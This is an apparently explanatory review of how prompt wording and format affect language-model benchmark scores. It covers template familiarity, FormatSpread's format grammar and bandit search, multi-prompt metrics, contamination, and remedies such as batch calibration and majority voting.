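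The researchers tried to fix this with a soft prompt, a set of trainable numbers placed in front of the input as extra words would be. They had GPT-4 paraphrase training instructions, then trained the soft prompt, leaving the model's own weights alone, so that the model would give similar probabilities to its possible outputs under an instruction and its paraphrase. On BIG-bench, accuracy with new instructions rose by 1.8 points for the smaller Flan-T5 and 3.7 for the smaller Alpaca, while accuracy with familiar ones barely changed. Retraining all the weights on the same paraphrases made both models worse. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it suits developers rather than outside evaluators.

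All these models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 13 billion parameters. The gap didn't shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, but this result is a poor basis for predicting how current models behave.

### An opposite result for T0

*Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (Orlanski, 2022) found that T0 did better with templates it hadn't been trained on. The study ran the 3-billion-parameter T0 with 95 templates on eight datasets and ranked the templates on each dataset, with 1 as the best. Templates from T0's training had a median rank of 50.25, compared with 42.00 for the others.

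"Familiar template" has a different meaning in each of the two studies. Sun and colleagues mostly used familiar instructions on the type of task they were written for. Orlanski moved templates between tasks, so a template for film reviews might be used for an inference question. Moving the templates also required changing their slots and answer lists, so T0 hadn't seen the "training" templates in quite that form.

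Listing the permitted answers made a much bigger difference than familiarity. Templates with a list had a median rank of 33.12, against 52.25 for those without, and templates that clearly separated the listed options, such as "A) yes B) no C) maybe", did better still, at 22.25. If the unfamiliar templates contained such lists more often, this alone could explain their advantage. Orlanski also found no significant correlation between a template's rank and the number of tokens it shared with the training templates, which doesn't fit well with the idea that novelty itself helps.

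The results for T0++ narrow the disagreement further. New instructions changed its score by less than one point on MMLU and on two of the three groups of BIG-bench tasks. Nearly all of its average drop came from yes-or-no tasks, where it lost 11.4 points. Outside yes-or-no questions, familiarity with the instructions seems to have mattered little for this family of models, and a difference in answer lists could easily have had a larger effect.

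### When a template set enters the training data

Published templates can end up in a model's training data, and the model's scores with them then partly measure familiarity. This has happened with the Flan collection. Sun and colleagues used its templates as their familiar instructions for Flan-T5, and some of the collection is in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model from 2024.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied what a model can learn from such templates. They trained OLMo-2 on facts and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The model's answers came to depend partly on these patterns. The 7-billion-parameter version got 92% right with the usual pattern and 51% when the same facts appeared in a pattern from another subject. It still scored 90% when the researchers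 kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites.

Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models with Flan templates. When they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, OLMo-2's accuracy on a sentiment dataset was 85% for templates they classed as familiar and 48% for the rest. GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. This evidence is weaker, because they classed a template as familiar for a given example if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. That rule would produce some gap even if training had no effect. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they can't confirm what the model was trained on. They also tested no reasoning models.

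The clearest parallel comes from IFEval, which tests whether models obey checkable demands such as a maximum number of sentences. Its 25 templates for these demands are public, and developers train on them. The technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4, for example, describes making training data from IFEval's list. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces 58 new templates. Many leading models scored above 80% on the old ones, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on the new ones. The new demands are also harder, so familiarity doesn't explain the whole gap. But in the paper's own training runs, even the numbers filled into a template mattered. Models that had practised with sentence limits of 20 to 40 did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models that had practised on the tested range.

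Training can also make a model familiar with the form in which a benchmark expects its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined four 7-billion-parameter models that seemed to improve on general multiple-choice tests after reinforcement learning on mathematics. About 82% of the measured gain vanished when Lyu re-scored the same outputs with a program that could also read answers outside the box used for final answers in mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model with a different training recipe showed almost no such effect. A mismatched format can also lower scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that two Qwen2.5 base models did much worse when given the questions in Qwen's official chat format.

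These studies don't test directly for a leaked set of prompt templates, but leaks of whole test questions are now well documented. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K's test questions and 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, with reference answers. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. Such a leak could also narrow the spread of scores across templates if the model recalls the answer under every wording.

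Reversals like ERNIE's may be uncommon. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that contamination raised most of their scores by similar amounts. Training on templates could have a similar effect if all developers did it equally, but developers choose their own training data. The simplest check, which Sun and colleagues used, is to write new templates for the same tasks and compare the scores. This has to be repeated with new templates because Sun and colleagues released their 319 instructions, other researchers reused them in 2024, and any model since then may have been trained on them.

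## Changing only the format: FormatSpread, 2023

Writing new templates by hand whenever the old ones may have leaked is slow. A program can generate as many as needed by keeping the words and changing only the punctuation, spacing, letter case and numbering. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that uses a grammar to generate equivalent formats and searches for the best and worst of them.

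Researchers at the time seldom reported how they formatted their prompts because they assumed it made little difference. Sclar and colleagues cite a June 2023 tweet in which Armen Aghajanyan reported that writing MMLU's options as (A) instead of A had raised an internal model's score by 6 to 10 points.

### A grammar instead of a list of templates

The grammar's basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for text. If $d$ is the descriptor, $s$ the separator and $f$ a rule for letter case, a field is

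$$B_1(d, s, f) := f(d)\; s\; \langle\text{text}\rangle$$

A format is a row of fields $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with the same spacing $c$ between them:

$$B_2(X_1, \dots, X_n, c) := X_1\, c\, X_2\, c \cdots c\, X_n$$

In "Passage: … || Answer: …", the descriptors are "Passage" and "Answer", the separator is a colon and a space, and the spacing is a pair of vertical bars. Here are three equivalent formats, with `\n` for a line break:

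| Format | Letter case | Separator | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PASSAGE: …\nANSWER: …` | capitals | colon and space | line break |
| `passage - …, answer - …` | lower case | hyphen with spaces | comma and space |
| `Passage::…; \nAnswer::…` | unchanged | double colon | semicolon and line break |

For multiple-choice questions, the grammar also varies the numbering (A, 1 or I) and the brackets around it. If A and B become I and II, the program makes the same change in the instruction and the expected answers. It writes the solved examples in the same format as the question. A few rules exclude odd layouts, such as a line break inside a field without one between fields.

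Sclar and colleagues wrote the grammar once, by hand, and checked that it could generate the formats of more than 100 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with human-written instructions. After that, nobody has to write or review each new format. Even a two-field format like the one above has several hundred variants. PromptSource, by comparison, asked its volunteers for 5 to 10 or more templates per dataset. Someone still has to write the original instruction and format for each task.

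The grammar keeps the descriptors and the instruction the same apart from letter case and option labels, so the meaning should stay the same. Sclar and colleagues relied on this design instead of asking people to compare the formats. Later evidence suggests this was reasonable. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes an IBM tool that makes 68 kinds of automatic text change. Tran had a Llama model judge whether the changed texts kept their meaning. Layout changes such as tabs and line wrapping passed every time, while word-level changes such as typing errors and synonyms passed 74% of the time.

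Some equivalent formats are unnatural, though. Few people would type "Passage::", and a format can put a semicolon right after the full stop that ends a passage. Sclar and colleagues inspected 10 formats for each of 20 tasks and found such unusual combinations in fewer than 20% of cases.

Because the grammar guarantees that all its formats mean the same thing, it can't turn "Passage" into "Text", put the question before the passage, ask "does it follow that", or replace "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false". Users could add synonyms for the descriptors, but Sclar and colleagues left them out to be sure the formats were equivalent. The grammar also keeps any fault in the original template. T0's HellaSwag templates probably failed because they listed the four endings, and every format generated from them would have listed the endings too.

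### Searching for the best and worst formats

Running 320 formats on 1,000 questions takes 320,000 evaluations for a single task. Many of these evaluations are of formats with middling scores, which don't affect the spread. FormatSpread therefore treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines without knowing how often each pays out. Each format is a machine, or "arm", and playing it means running the model on a small batch of questions, say 20, that it hasn't yet tried in that format.

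The search goes as follows:

1. The program gives each format a Beta distribution, a curve showing which accuracies between 0 and 1 are plausible. Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set its shape, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. At the start, $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 5x/(1-x)$, where $x$ is the accuracy with the task's original format. (The program raises $\alpha$ to 1.1 if it would be lower.) If $x$ is 60%, $\alpha$ is 7.5 and the mean is also 60%.
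2. It draws a random accuracy from every curve and picks the format with the highest draw. This is known as Thompson sampling.
3. It runs that format on a new batch, then adds the number of right answers to $\alpha$ and the number of wrong ones to $\beta$. After 15 right answers out of 20, the format in our example has $\alpha = 22.5$, $\beta = 10$ and a mean of 69%. The curve is also narrower.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used half the budget.
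5. It spends the other half looking for the worst format. It keeps all the counts but now picks the lowest draw each time.

The random draws keep the program from dropping a format too early. A format with few results has a wide curve, so it will sometimes get a high draw and be tested on another batch, while a format with many poor results almost never will.

With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, this method found a spread within 1 point of the true one. Dividing the evaluations equally among the formats came within 4 points, and UCB, another bandit method, came within 11.

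A simpler approach would be to start from a decent format and improve it one change at a time. Sclar and colleagues tested this idea on chains of three formats, each one change away from the last. Accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both in about a third of the chains, as it would if the formats were in random order. Good formats apparently don't cluster together, so finding one improvement wouldn't help the search find the next.

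FormatSpread finds only the highest and lowest scores across formats, so measuring how a typical format performs requires a method that estimates the whole distribution of scores.

### Results for the models of 2023

The main experiment used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with ten random formats for each. It tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 and two versions of Falcon-7B, with one or five solved examples in the prompt. The examples and their order stayed fixed.

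The median spread was 7.5 points. For every LLaMA-2 setting, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points, and the largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Spreads remained large with bigger models, more examples and instruction tuning.

The spread across ten formats is only a lower bound on the spread across all formats, because adding formats can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but can't narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

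This bound applies to scores on the particular questions used, and chance widens the spread of those scores. If ten formats all had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best and worst would still differ by about 5 points on 1,000 questions. Chance should contribute less here because the formats are tested on the same questions and produce many of the same answers, but some of the 7.5-point median spread is probably still noise. The spreads of 15 points and more are too large to be due to chance alone.

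For two more expensive models, they ran the full search with 320 formats and 40,000 evaluations per task:

| Model | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 17.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 56.2 |

The GPT-3.5 runs cost under $10 per task on average, or less than about $530 for all 53 tasks. The figures for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B aren't strictly comparable. Sclar and colleagues marked LLaMA-2-70B's answers by likelihood scoring, but GPT-3.5's interface didn't provide the full probabilities, so they checked whether its output began with the right answer. On the smaller models, this second method produced larger spreads, with medians of 12 to 28 points, so GPT-3.5's lower median spread is unlikely to come from more lenient marking.

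Some of the largest effects came from tiny changes. One task asks whether a passage contains a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing at random among the four categories would score about 25%, so with the colons the model was probably choosing one rare category almost every time. With the other marking method, accuracy was higher with the colons (61.2%) than without them (33.2%), so likelihood scoring may be part of the cause.

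### Why no format is neutral

The better of two formats for one model is often the worse one for another, so benchmark makers can't rely on a single good format for every model. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats across models. The format that did worse with one model also did worse with the other in 57% of cases for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, 56% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and 61% for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Unrelated rankings would agree 50% of the time.

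These percentages may understate the agreement, since they include pairs of formats with nearly equal scores, whose order is mostly luck. The comparisons between models are stronger evidence. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points with one format, the probability that the loser won by at least 2 points with a different format was 0.141. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. For LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, the probability was 0.140, and both results were significant in 47% of reversals.

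So two research teams could test the same two models on the same 1,000 questions and get significant but opposite results, even if each team used one format for both models.

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Mind Your Format*, using 21 models and four classification datasets. Their templates also varied some of the wording, such as "sentiment: …" and "It was …". They counted a template as transferring between two set-ups if it was among the ten best of 30 in both. The best templates didn't transfer reliably, even between models of the same family or between different sets of solved examples. They also couldn't rule out any component as bad, because combinations of weak parts sometimes did best.

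Sclar and colleagues recommend that papers comparing models report a range of scores across formats. They consider a single format acceptable for someone building a product, who only needs one that works well with the chosen model.

### Newer models

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, repeated the test on 52 of the 53 tasks, dropping one for labelling errors. They used eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. To save money, they tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on only ten of the tasks. On those ten, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The two large models' spreads still reached 8 to 10 points on individual tasks.

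They conclude that scale improves robustness. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) concludes the opposite after changing only the character between solved examples. Across 30 characters, three small open models had spreads of 18 to 29 points on MMLU, and GPT-4o had a spread of 46. But the evidence on size is mixed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a smaller spread than the 8-billion one on MMLU and on ARC, a science test, and a larger spread only on CommonsenseQA. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the characters but fell to 33.0% with a question mark, so a few bad characters account for most of its spread.

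The two studies also changed different parts of the prompt. Sclar and colleagues always put line breaks between the examples, while the other study varied the separator. If the separator is a question mark, for instance, a model may not detect where each example ends. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Llama 70B's average on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8%, so failure to detect these boundaries seems to explain much of the loss on that test.

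Results from 2026 suggest that layout matters little for current models until the prompt gets very long. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) invented a book of facts about 8,780 fictional entities and presented it as plain text, prose, a table or Markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists). The models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recalled nearly everything in all four layouts up to at least 64,000 tokens. Closer to each model's limit, results differed more between layouts, and one model had a spread of 48 points at 128,000 tokens. The best layout for one model at one length was the worst in another case, so there was no neutral choice here either. Eliav varied the layout of the source material instead of the punctuation of a short question, so the study doesn't show how these models would do on the FormatSpread tasks.

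### What reduced the effect

Seleznyov and colleagues also compared remedies on the eight open models, using ordinary prompts with two solved examples as the baseline. The whole study took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

Batch calibration worked best. It assumes that a format can make a model favour one answer regardless of the question, as the colons seem to have done in the stereotype task. For each permitted answer $y$, it averages the log-probability over a batch of $B$ questions and subtracts this average before choosing:

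$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \left[ \log p(y \mid x_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_k) \right]$$

This significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them, with almost no extra computation. It requires access to the probabilities and a fixed list of answers, and it assumes that the correct answers are fairly evenly distributed. If 90% of them are "yes", a high average probability for "yes" is right, and the method wrongly corrects for it. When the researchers made the tasks this lopsided, batch calibration did worse on average than the ordinary prompts.

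Template ensembles, which Voronov and colleagues had proposed, average the model's probabilities over several formats. The ensembles here used five, so they took five times as many runs as a single format. They reduced the spread on four of the eight models but also lowered accuracy, since one bad format could bring down the average.

Fine-tuning the models on prompts in varied formats greatly raised accuracy, but it reduced the spread on only one model and increased it on another. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* likewise found that fine-tuning with random separating characters didn't help. Both studies trained only a small set of added weights, so more thorough training might do better.

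All eight open models were also less consistent across formats when they wrote out an answer than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. A model that writes its answer can fail by using the wrong form. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) reports average spreads across five prompt designs ranging from 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B to 76 for Phi-4, mostly because the marking program couldn't read some of the answers. Unlike FormatSpread's formats, those designs weren't equivalent. They asked for different forms of output, and one requested written reasoning although every answer had a limit of 24 tokens.

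For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues took a majority vote among the answers from several formats, which doesn't require probabilities. The vote reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, and lowered the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Accuracy barely changed. Some reduction in spread is to be expected, because a vote dilutes the influence of any one format. A voted score describes the model together with the voting procedure, so it may overstate how consistent the model will be for someone who asks each question once.

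## Machine-written paraphrases: the call for multi-prompt evaluation, 2024

FormatSpread can produce hundreds of formats for a task, but its grammar can't reword the instruction. A language model can do that almost as quickly, though it may accidentally change the task. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 5,000 instruction templates, checked them by hand, and tested up to 16 models with them. They argue that a score from a single template is very weak evidence of how good a model is or how it compares with others, and they propose three metrics to summarise scores across many templates.

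### Three ways to ask for a template

The templates were for 25 tasks from two benchmarks. Ten were the LMENTRY tasks on which earlier models had scored lowest. LMENTRY consists of small word puzzles, such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter or choosing which of two words rhymes with a third. The other 15 came from BIG-bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier models did worse than the average person. It includes logic puzzles and arguments that may contain a formal fallacy.

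GPT-3.5 started from the benchmark's own template for each task and wrote new ones by three methods:

- Rephrasing takes one request, which asks the model to reword the original.
- Chain of thought also takes one request, but with a sequence of steps. The model first describes the task and then writes several templates for it.
- Gradual generation takes three requests. The model describes the task, then writes an instruction that would fit some sample inputs and their correct outputs, and finally turns this material into a template.

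A member of the research group then read the templates and rejected any that were incoherent or didn't fit the task.

| Method | LMENTRY: written | LMENTRY: correct | BIG-bench Hard: written | BIG-bench Hard: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 461 | 88.5% | 734 | 85.4% |
| Chain of thought | 1,286 | 96.0% | 775 | 81.3% |
| Gradual generation | 652 | 78.8% | 1,091 | 85.9% |
| Published total | 2,429 | 90.0% | 2,615 | 84.5% |

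(The totals exceed the sums of the rows by 45, which is the number of original templates. GPT-3.5 therefore wrote 4,999, and leaving out the originals barely changes the percentages.)

Chain of thought was the most accurate method on LMENTRY and the least accurate on BIG-bench Hard. An error rate measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even with the same model and method.

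A second annotator judged 375 of the templates, 15 from each task. The two annotators agreed on 95.3% of the LMENTRY templates and 91.6% of the BIG-bench Hard ones. High agreement is easy to reach when most templates are fine, since two people who each approved 90% of them at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

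$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa was 0.774 for LMENTRY but 0.491 for BIG-bench Hard. Judging by the published percentages, both annotators approved about 195 of the 225 BIG-bench Hard templates, both rejected about 11, and they disagreed about 19. Most of the rejected templates were therefore rejected by only one annotator. On LMENTRY, both rejected about 14 templates and they disagreed about 7. It seems harder to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning of an instruction when the task itself is harder.

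### The test runs

The researchers ran each template on up to 100 randomly chosen examples. For LMENTRY they used 16 instruction-tuned open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, including several sizes of Flan-T5, two of T0 and two of Alpaca. All the models did poorly on BIG-bench Hard, so for that benchmark the researchers kept only the 11 largest and added an example of the expected output format to every template.

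This came to about 6.5 million evaluations, covering 25 of the study's 39 tasks. The other 14 used a much smaller set of human-written instructions. The main study left out commercial models because running everything on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars, and because companies reportedly alter the prompts they receive in ways they don't disclose.

### How far the templates agree on a ranking

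Each template puts the models in an order from best to worst. Kendall's W measures how similar these orders are across the whole template set, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orders. With $m$ templates and $n$ models, add up each model's ranks across the templates, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\,(n^3 - n)}$$

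Here is an invented example with three models and three templates:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The mean sum is 6, so the squared deviations are 4, 0 and 4, and $S$ is 8. $W$ is 12 × 8 / (9 × 24), or 0.44. If all three templates had ranked the models A, B, C, the sums would have been 3, 6 and 9, and $W$ would have been 1. With a large template set, $W$ is almost the same as the average Spearman correlation between each pair of templates' rankings.

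W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on LMENTRY and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard, which makes the LMENTRY results more worrying. Mizrahi and colleagues call agreement strong only when W is about 0.85 or higher, and only two of the 25 tasks reached that level. This standard is strict, because templates with a W of 0.8 rank the models in broadly the same order.

The difference between the two benchmarks may not come from the tasks alone. The BIG-bench Hard templates contained an example of the output format, which probably prevented some answers in the wrong form, and the five smallest models were missing from that benchmark.

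Chance also lowers W, because it determines the order of models with similar scores. The lowest value, 0.271, is for the task of writing a word without a given letter. The published accuracies for this task are all multiples of 1/26, so it probably has one example for each letter of the alphabet instead of 100. A single answer then changes a score by almost 4 points, which is enough to reorder closely matched models.

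To compare just two templates, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs ranked in the same order under both templates, and $Q$ is the number ranked in opposite orders. $T$ is the number of pairs tied only under the first template, and $U$ is the number tied only under the second. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the invented example, A beats C under both templates 2 and 3, but the other two pairs are in opposite orders, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

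On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates had a negative tau. The researchers' examples each use the pair with the lowest tau on a task. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0++ ranked first of the 11 models with one template and ninth with the other. On an LMENTRY task, both Alpaca models ranked near the top with one template and last with the other.

These are extreme cases by design. A set of 150 templates contains 11,175 pairs, so the worst pair will look bad even if most pairs agree fairly well. The worst pair shows how misleading an unlucky choice of template could be, but W is a better guide to what usually happens.

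Ranking models on the benchmarks' original templates alone would also have favoured some and penalised others. With LMENTRY's original wording, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average across all templates on seven of the ten tasks. The largest Flan-T5 scored 3.8 standard deviations below its average on one task with the original wording.

### Edits of one word

Some of the machine-written templates differed by a single word. One was "Write a word that excludes the letter", followed by the letter, and another used "lacks" instead of "excludes". Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 from 54% to 12% but raised that of the 3-billion-parameter version from 19% to 81%. Across all pairs of templates with this edit, the smaller model lost 28 points on average and the larger one gained 46. If the task has 26 examples,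 the smaller model went from 14 right answers to 3 on the quoted pair and the larger one from 5 to 21, changes too large to plausibly be chance alone.

Adding "Q:" to a template lowered the average scores of six models by 20 to 61 points and changed the other ten models' averages by less than 10 points. People would hardly notice this edit, but it may lead a model to continue the text in a different form.

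Most effects were smaller. The researchers report average changes for 22 common small edits on LMENTRY, and the change was under 10 points for about four-fifths of the combinations of edit and model. But a benchmark's author couldn't have known in advance which edits would matter, or for which models.

### Human-written instructions and commercial models

The models might have seen similar paraphrases during training, which would make some templates easier for reasons unrelated to their wording. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with instructions that graduate students had written for Sun and colleagues after the models were trained. These instructions covered 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a subset of BIG-bench, with 7 to 12 instructions per task.

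W ranged from 0.32 to 0.91, with five tasks below 0.6 and three above 0.85. Rankings can therefore also be unstable when people write the templates. Differences between templates were statistically significant on 7 of the 14 tasks, compared with 21 of 25 in the main study, though with so few templates the test is less likely to detect a real difference. No task had both kinds of template, so the study can't show whether people's rewordings cause more or less variation than GPT-3.5's.

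A smaller test used four OpenAI models on LMENTRY: davinci, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5. To estimate a model's average cheaply, the researchers drew a random template for each example, scored the model on the whole set, and repeated this 20 times. To estimate its maximum, they tried all the templates on 10 examples, tried the best 100 on another 10, and then ran the best 10 of those on the remaining examples.

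The original template beat the estimated average in 72.5% of the 40 combinations of model and task. Davinci, the oldest of the four models, scored 21 points above its average with the original templates. But with templates found by the search, text-davinci-002 scored above 90% on eight of the ten tasks. Its scores with the original templates were lower, so testing with only one template could seriously underestimate the model's ability.

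Putting quotation marks around the words in "Compare the length of … and …. Which one is longer?" raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 4% to 70%. The same change to a question about which word has more letters lowered its accuracy from 55% to 24%. Guessing between two words should score about 50%, so 4% suggests the model was answering in a form the marking program didn't accept. The BIG-bench tasks used exact matching, which is also strict about form. Hua and colleagues later found much smaller effects from prompt changes when they tested newer models and used a judge model to mark the answers.

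The study's open models all date from 2023 or earlier, and many of the largest effects come from puzzles about letters and rhymes. Models read text as tokens instead of letters, so these puzzles are an unusual test of language ability. The study is good evidence that one template was unreliable for such models and tasks, but it doesn't show how large the effects would be in current models.

### Three metrics for three kinds of user

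Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary of many scores depends on who will use it. Let $\varepsilon(M,T,i)$ be the score of model $M$ on task $T$ with template $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $I_T$ be the template set. The first two metrics are the maximum and the average:

$$MaxP = \max_{i \in I_T} \varepsilon(M,T,i) \qquad AvgP = \frac{1}{|I_T|}\sum_{i \in I_T}\varepsilon(M,T,i)$$

The maximum score across templates suits a developer building a product for one task, who can choose the template that works best and insert every user's input into it. The average suits the developers of a language model, who want to report how it does across many wordings.

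The third metric, the combined performance score, is for someone choosing a model for many applications or for a chatbot. It multiplies the maximum by a "saturation" score, which is high when the average is close to the maximum:

$$Sat = 1 - (MaxP - AvgP) \qquad CPS = Sat \times MaxP$$

On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 0.74 with its best template and 0.17 on average. The gap between the two is 0.57, so its saturation is 1 − 0.57, or 0.43, and its combined score is 0.43 × 0.74, or about 0.32. A model that scored 0.32 with every template would get the same combined score.

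Falcon-7B tied for first place on this task by maximum score, despite its low average. Across LMENTRY, LLaMA-based models competed well with the T5 family by maximum score but tended to have lower averages, because they scored under 5% with many of the templates. On most tasks in the study, the top three models under the original template weren't the same three as by maximum or average score.

The maximum suits the product developer's need, but luck inflates it, as it does the spread. If 200 templates all had a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors, the best would score about 64% on 100 questions. Real templates share their questions, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. The researchers advise testing the chosen template on new examples, but the formula doesn't include this step, so a published maximum may not reflect it. Like the spread, the maximum also tends to rise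 with the number of templates, so maxima from sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

The average is a good measure of typical performance over the template set. The researchers also recommend it for assessing robustness, but it's less suitable for that, because a model that scores 60% with each of two templates has the same average as one that scores 100% and 20%. An average over machine-written templates also gives equal weight to each wording that GPT-3.5 produced, however often people would use it.

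Of the metrics, the combined score fits its stated purpose least well. Chatbot users write their own prompts, so someone choosing a model for a chatbot should care about the model's bad results, but these affect the score only through the average. The invented Models A and B in the opening section, with maxima of 0.80 and 0.62 and averages of 0.60 and 0.61, get combined scores of 0.64 and 0.61. A therefore ranks higher, although B has the higher average and a far better worst case.

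The combined score can also fall when a model gets better at its best template. For a fixed average $a$, the score is $MaxP\,(1 - MaxP + a)$, which rises until the maximum reaches $(1+a)/2$ and then declines. With Falcon-7B's average of 0.17, a maximum of 0.585 would give the highest combined score, 0.34. Falcon-7B's actual maximum is 0.74, which gives a score of only 0.32. Reporting the maximum, average and minimum separately would avoid both problems.

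Other benchmark makers have nevertheless adopted the metrics. Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025), in *Evalita-LLM*, use all three for a benchmark of ten Italian tasks. During development, they tested their prompts on a group of models and discarded any that none of the models understood. This removes useless prompts, but it also limits the average to wordings that had already worked for at least one model.

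### Whether anyone needs to check the paraphrases

Reading 5,000 templates is a lot of work, and Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that others can skip it. They ranked the models with all the templates, then again without the rejected ones. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

| Metric | LMENTRY | BIG-bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.978 | 0.983 |
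| Combined | 0.948 | 0.966 |

The rankings hardly changed. The LMENTRY column excludes one task whose rankings did change, mostly because of an error in the benchmark's scoring program. This is convincing evidence that unchecked templates can be good enough for ranking models by their average scores on tasks like these. Only 10% to 16% of the templates were faulty, and a faulty template tends to lower every model's score.

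For the same reason, the result doesn't extend to the scores. If a model averages 60% with correct templates and 0% with the faulty 10% of templates, its overall average is 54%. All the models could lose a similar amount without changing rank. The minimum and the spread are even more sensitive to faulty templates, since a single one can determine both.

The result also does not show that unchecked templates are safe for harder or more specialised tasks. Asking whether an argument is "convincing" instead of "valid" would be harmless in conversation but would change the question in a logic test. The low kappa on BIG-bench Hard suggests that even careful readers miss some faults or disagree about what counts as one. Error rates could be higher in fields such as medicine or law, where a small change of wording can change the right answer.

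A later study also found stable rankings but uncertain scores when questions were reworded. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o-mini write five versions of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models. The rankings on original and reworded questions had a tau above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, but most models were less accurate on the reworded questions. On MMLU, accuracy fell for 28 of the 34 models.

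Nobody had checked the rewordings by hand, so some of the fall may come from faulty questions. As evidence of quality, Lunardi and colleagues point out that models gave more distinct answers as rewordings were added. But adding rewordings can't reduce the number of distinct answers, whether the rewordings are good or bad. They also told GPT-4o-mini to complete any sentence fragments. HellaSwag's questions are unfinished passages, so a rewording that finished one could have spoiled it. Lunardi and colleagues write that the rewordings need further validation, including manual checks.

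By 2026, researchers were often using models to check the paraphrases as well. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings and two other models judged whether each one meant the same as the original. An inference model then tested whether each version implied the other. Testing both directions should catch a rewording that adds a condition, because it would imply the original but the original would not imply it.

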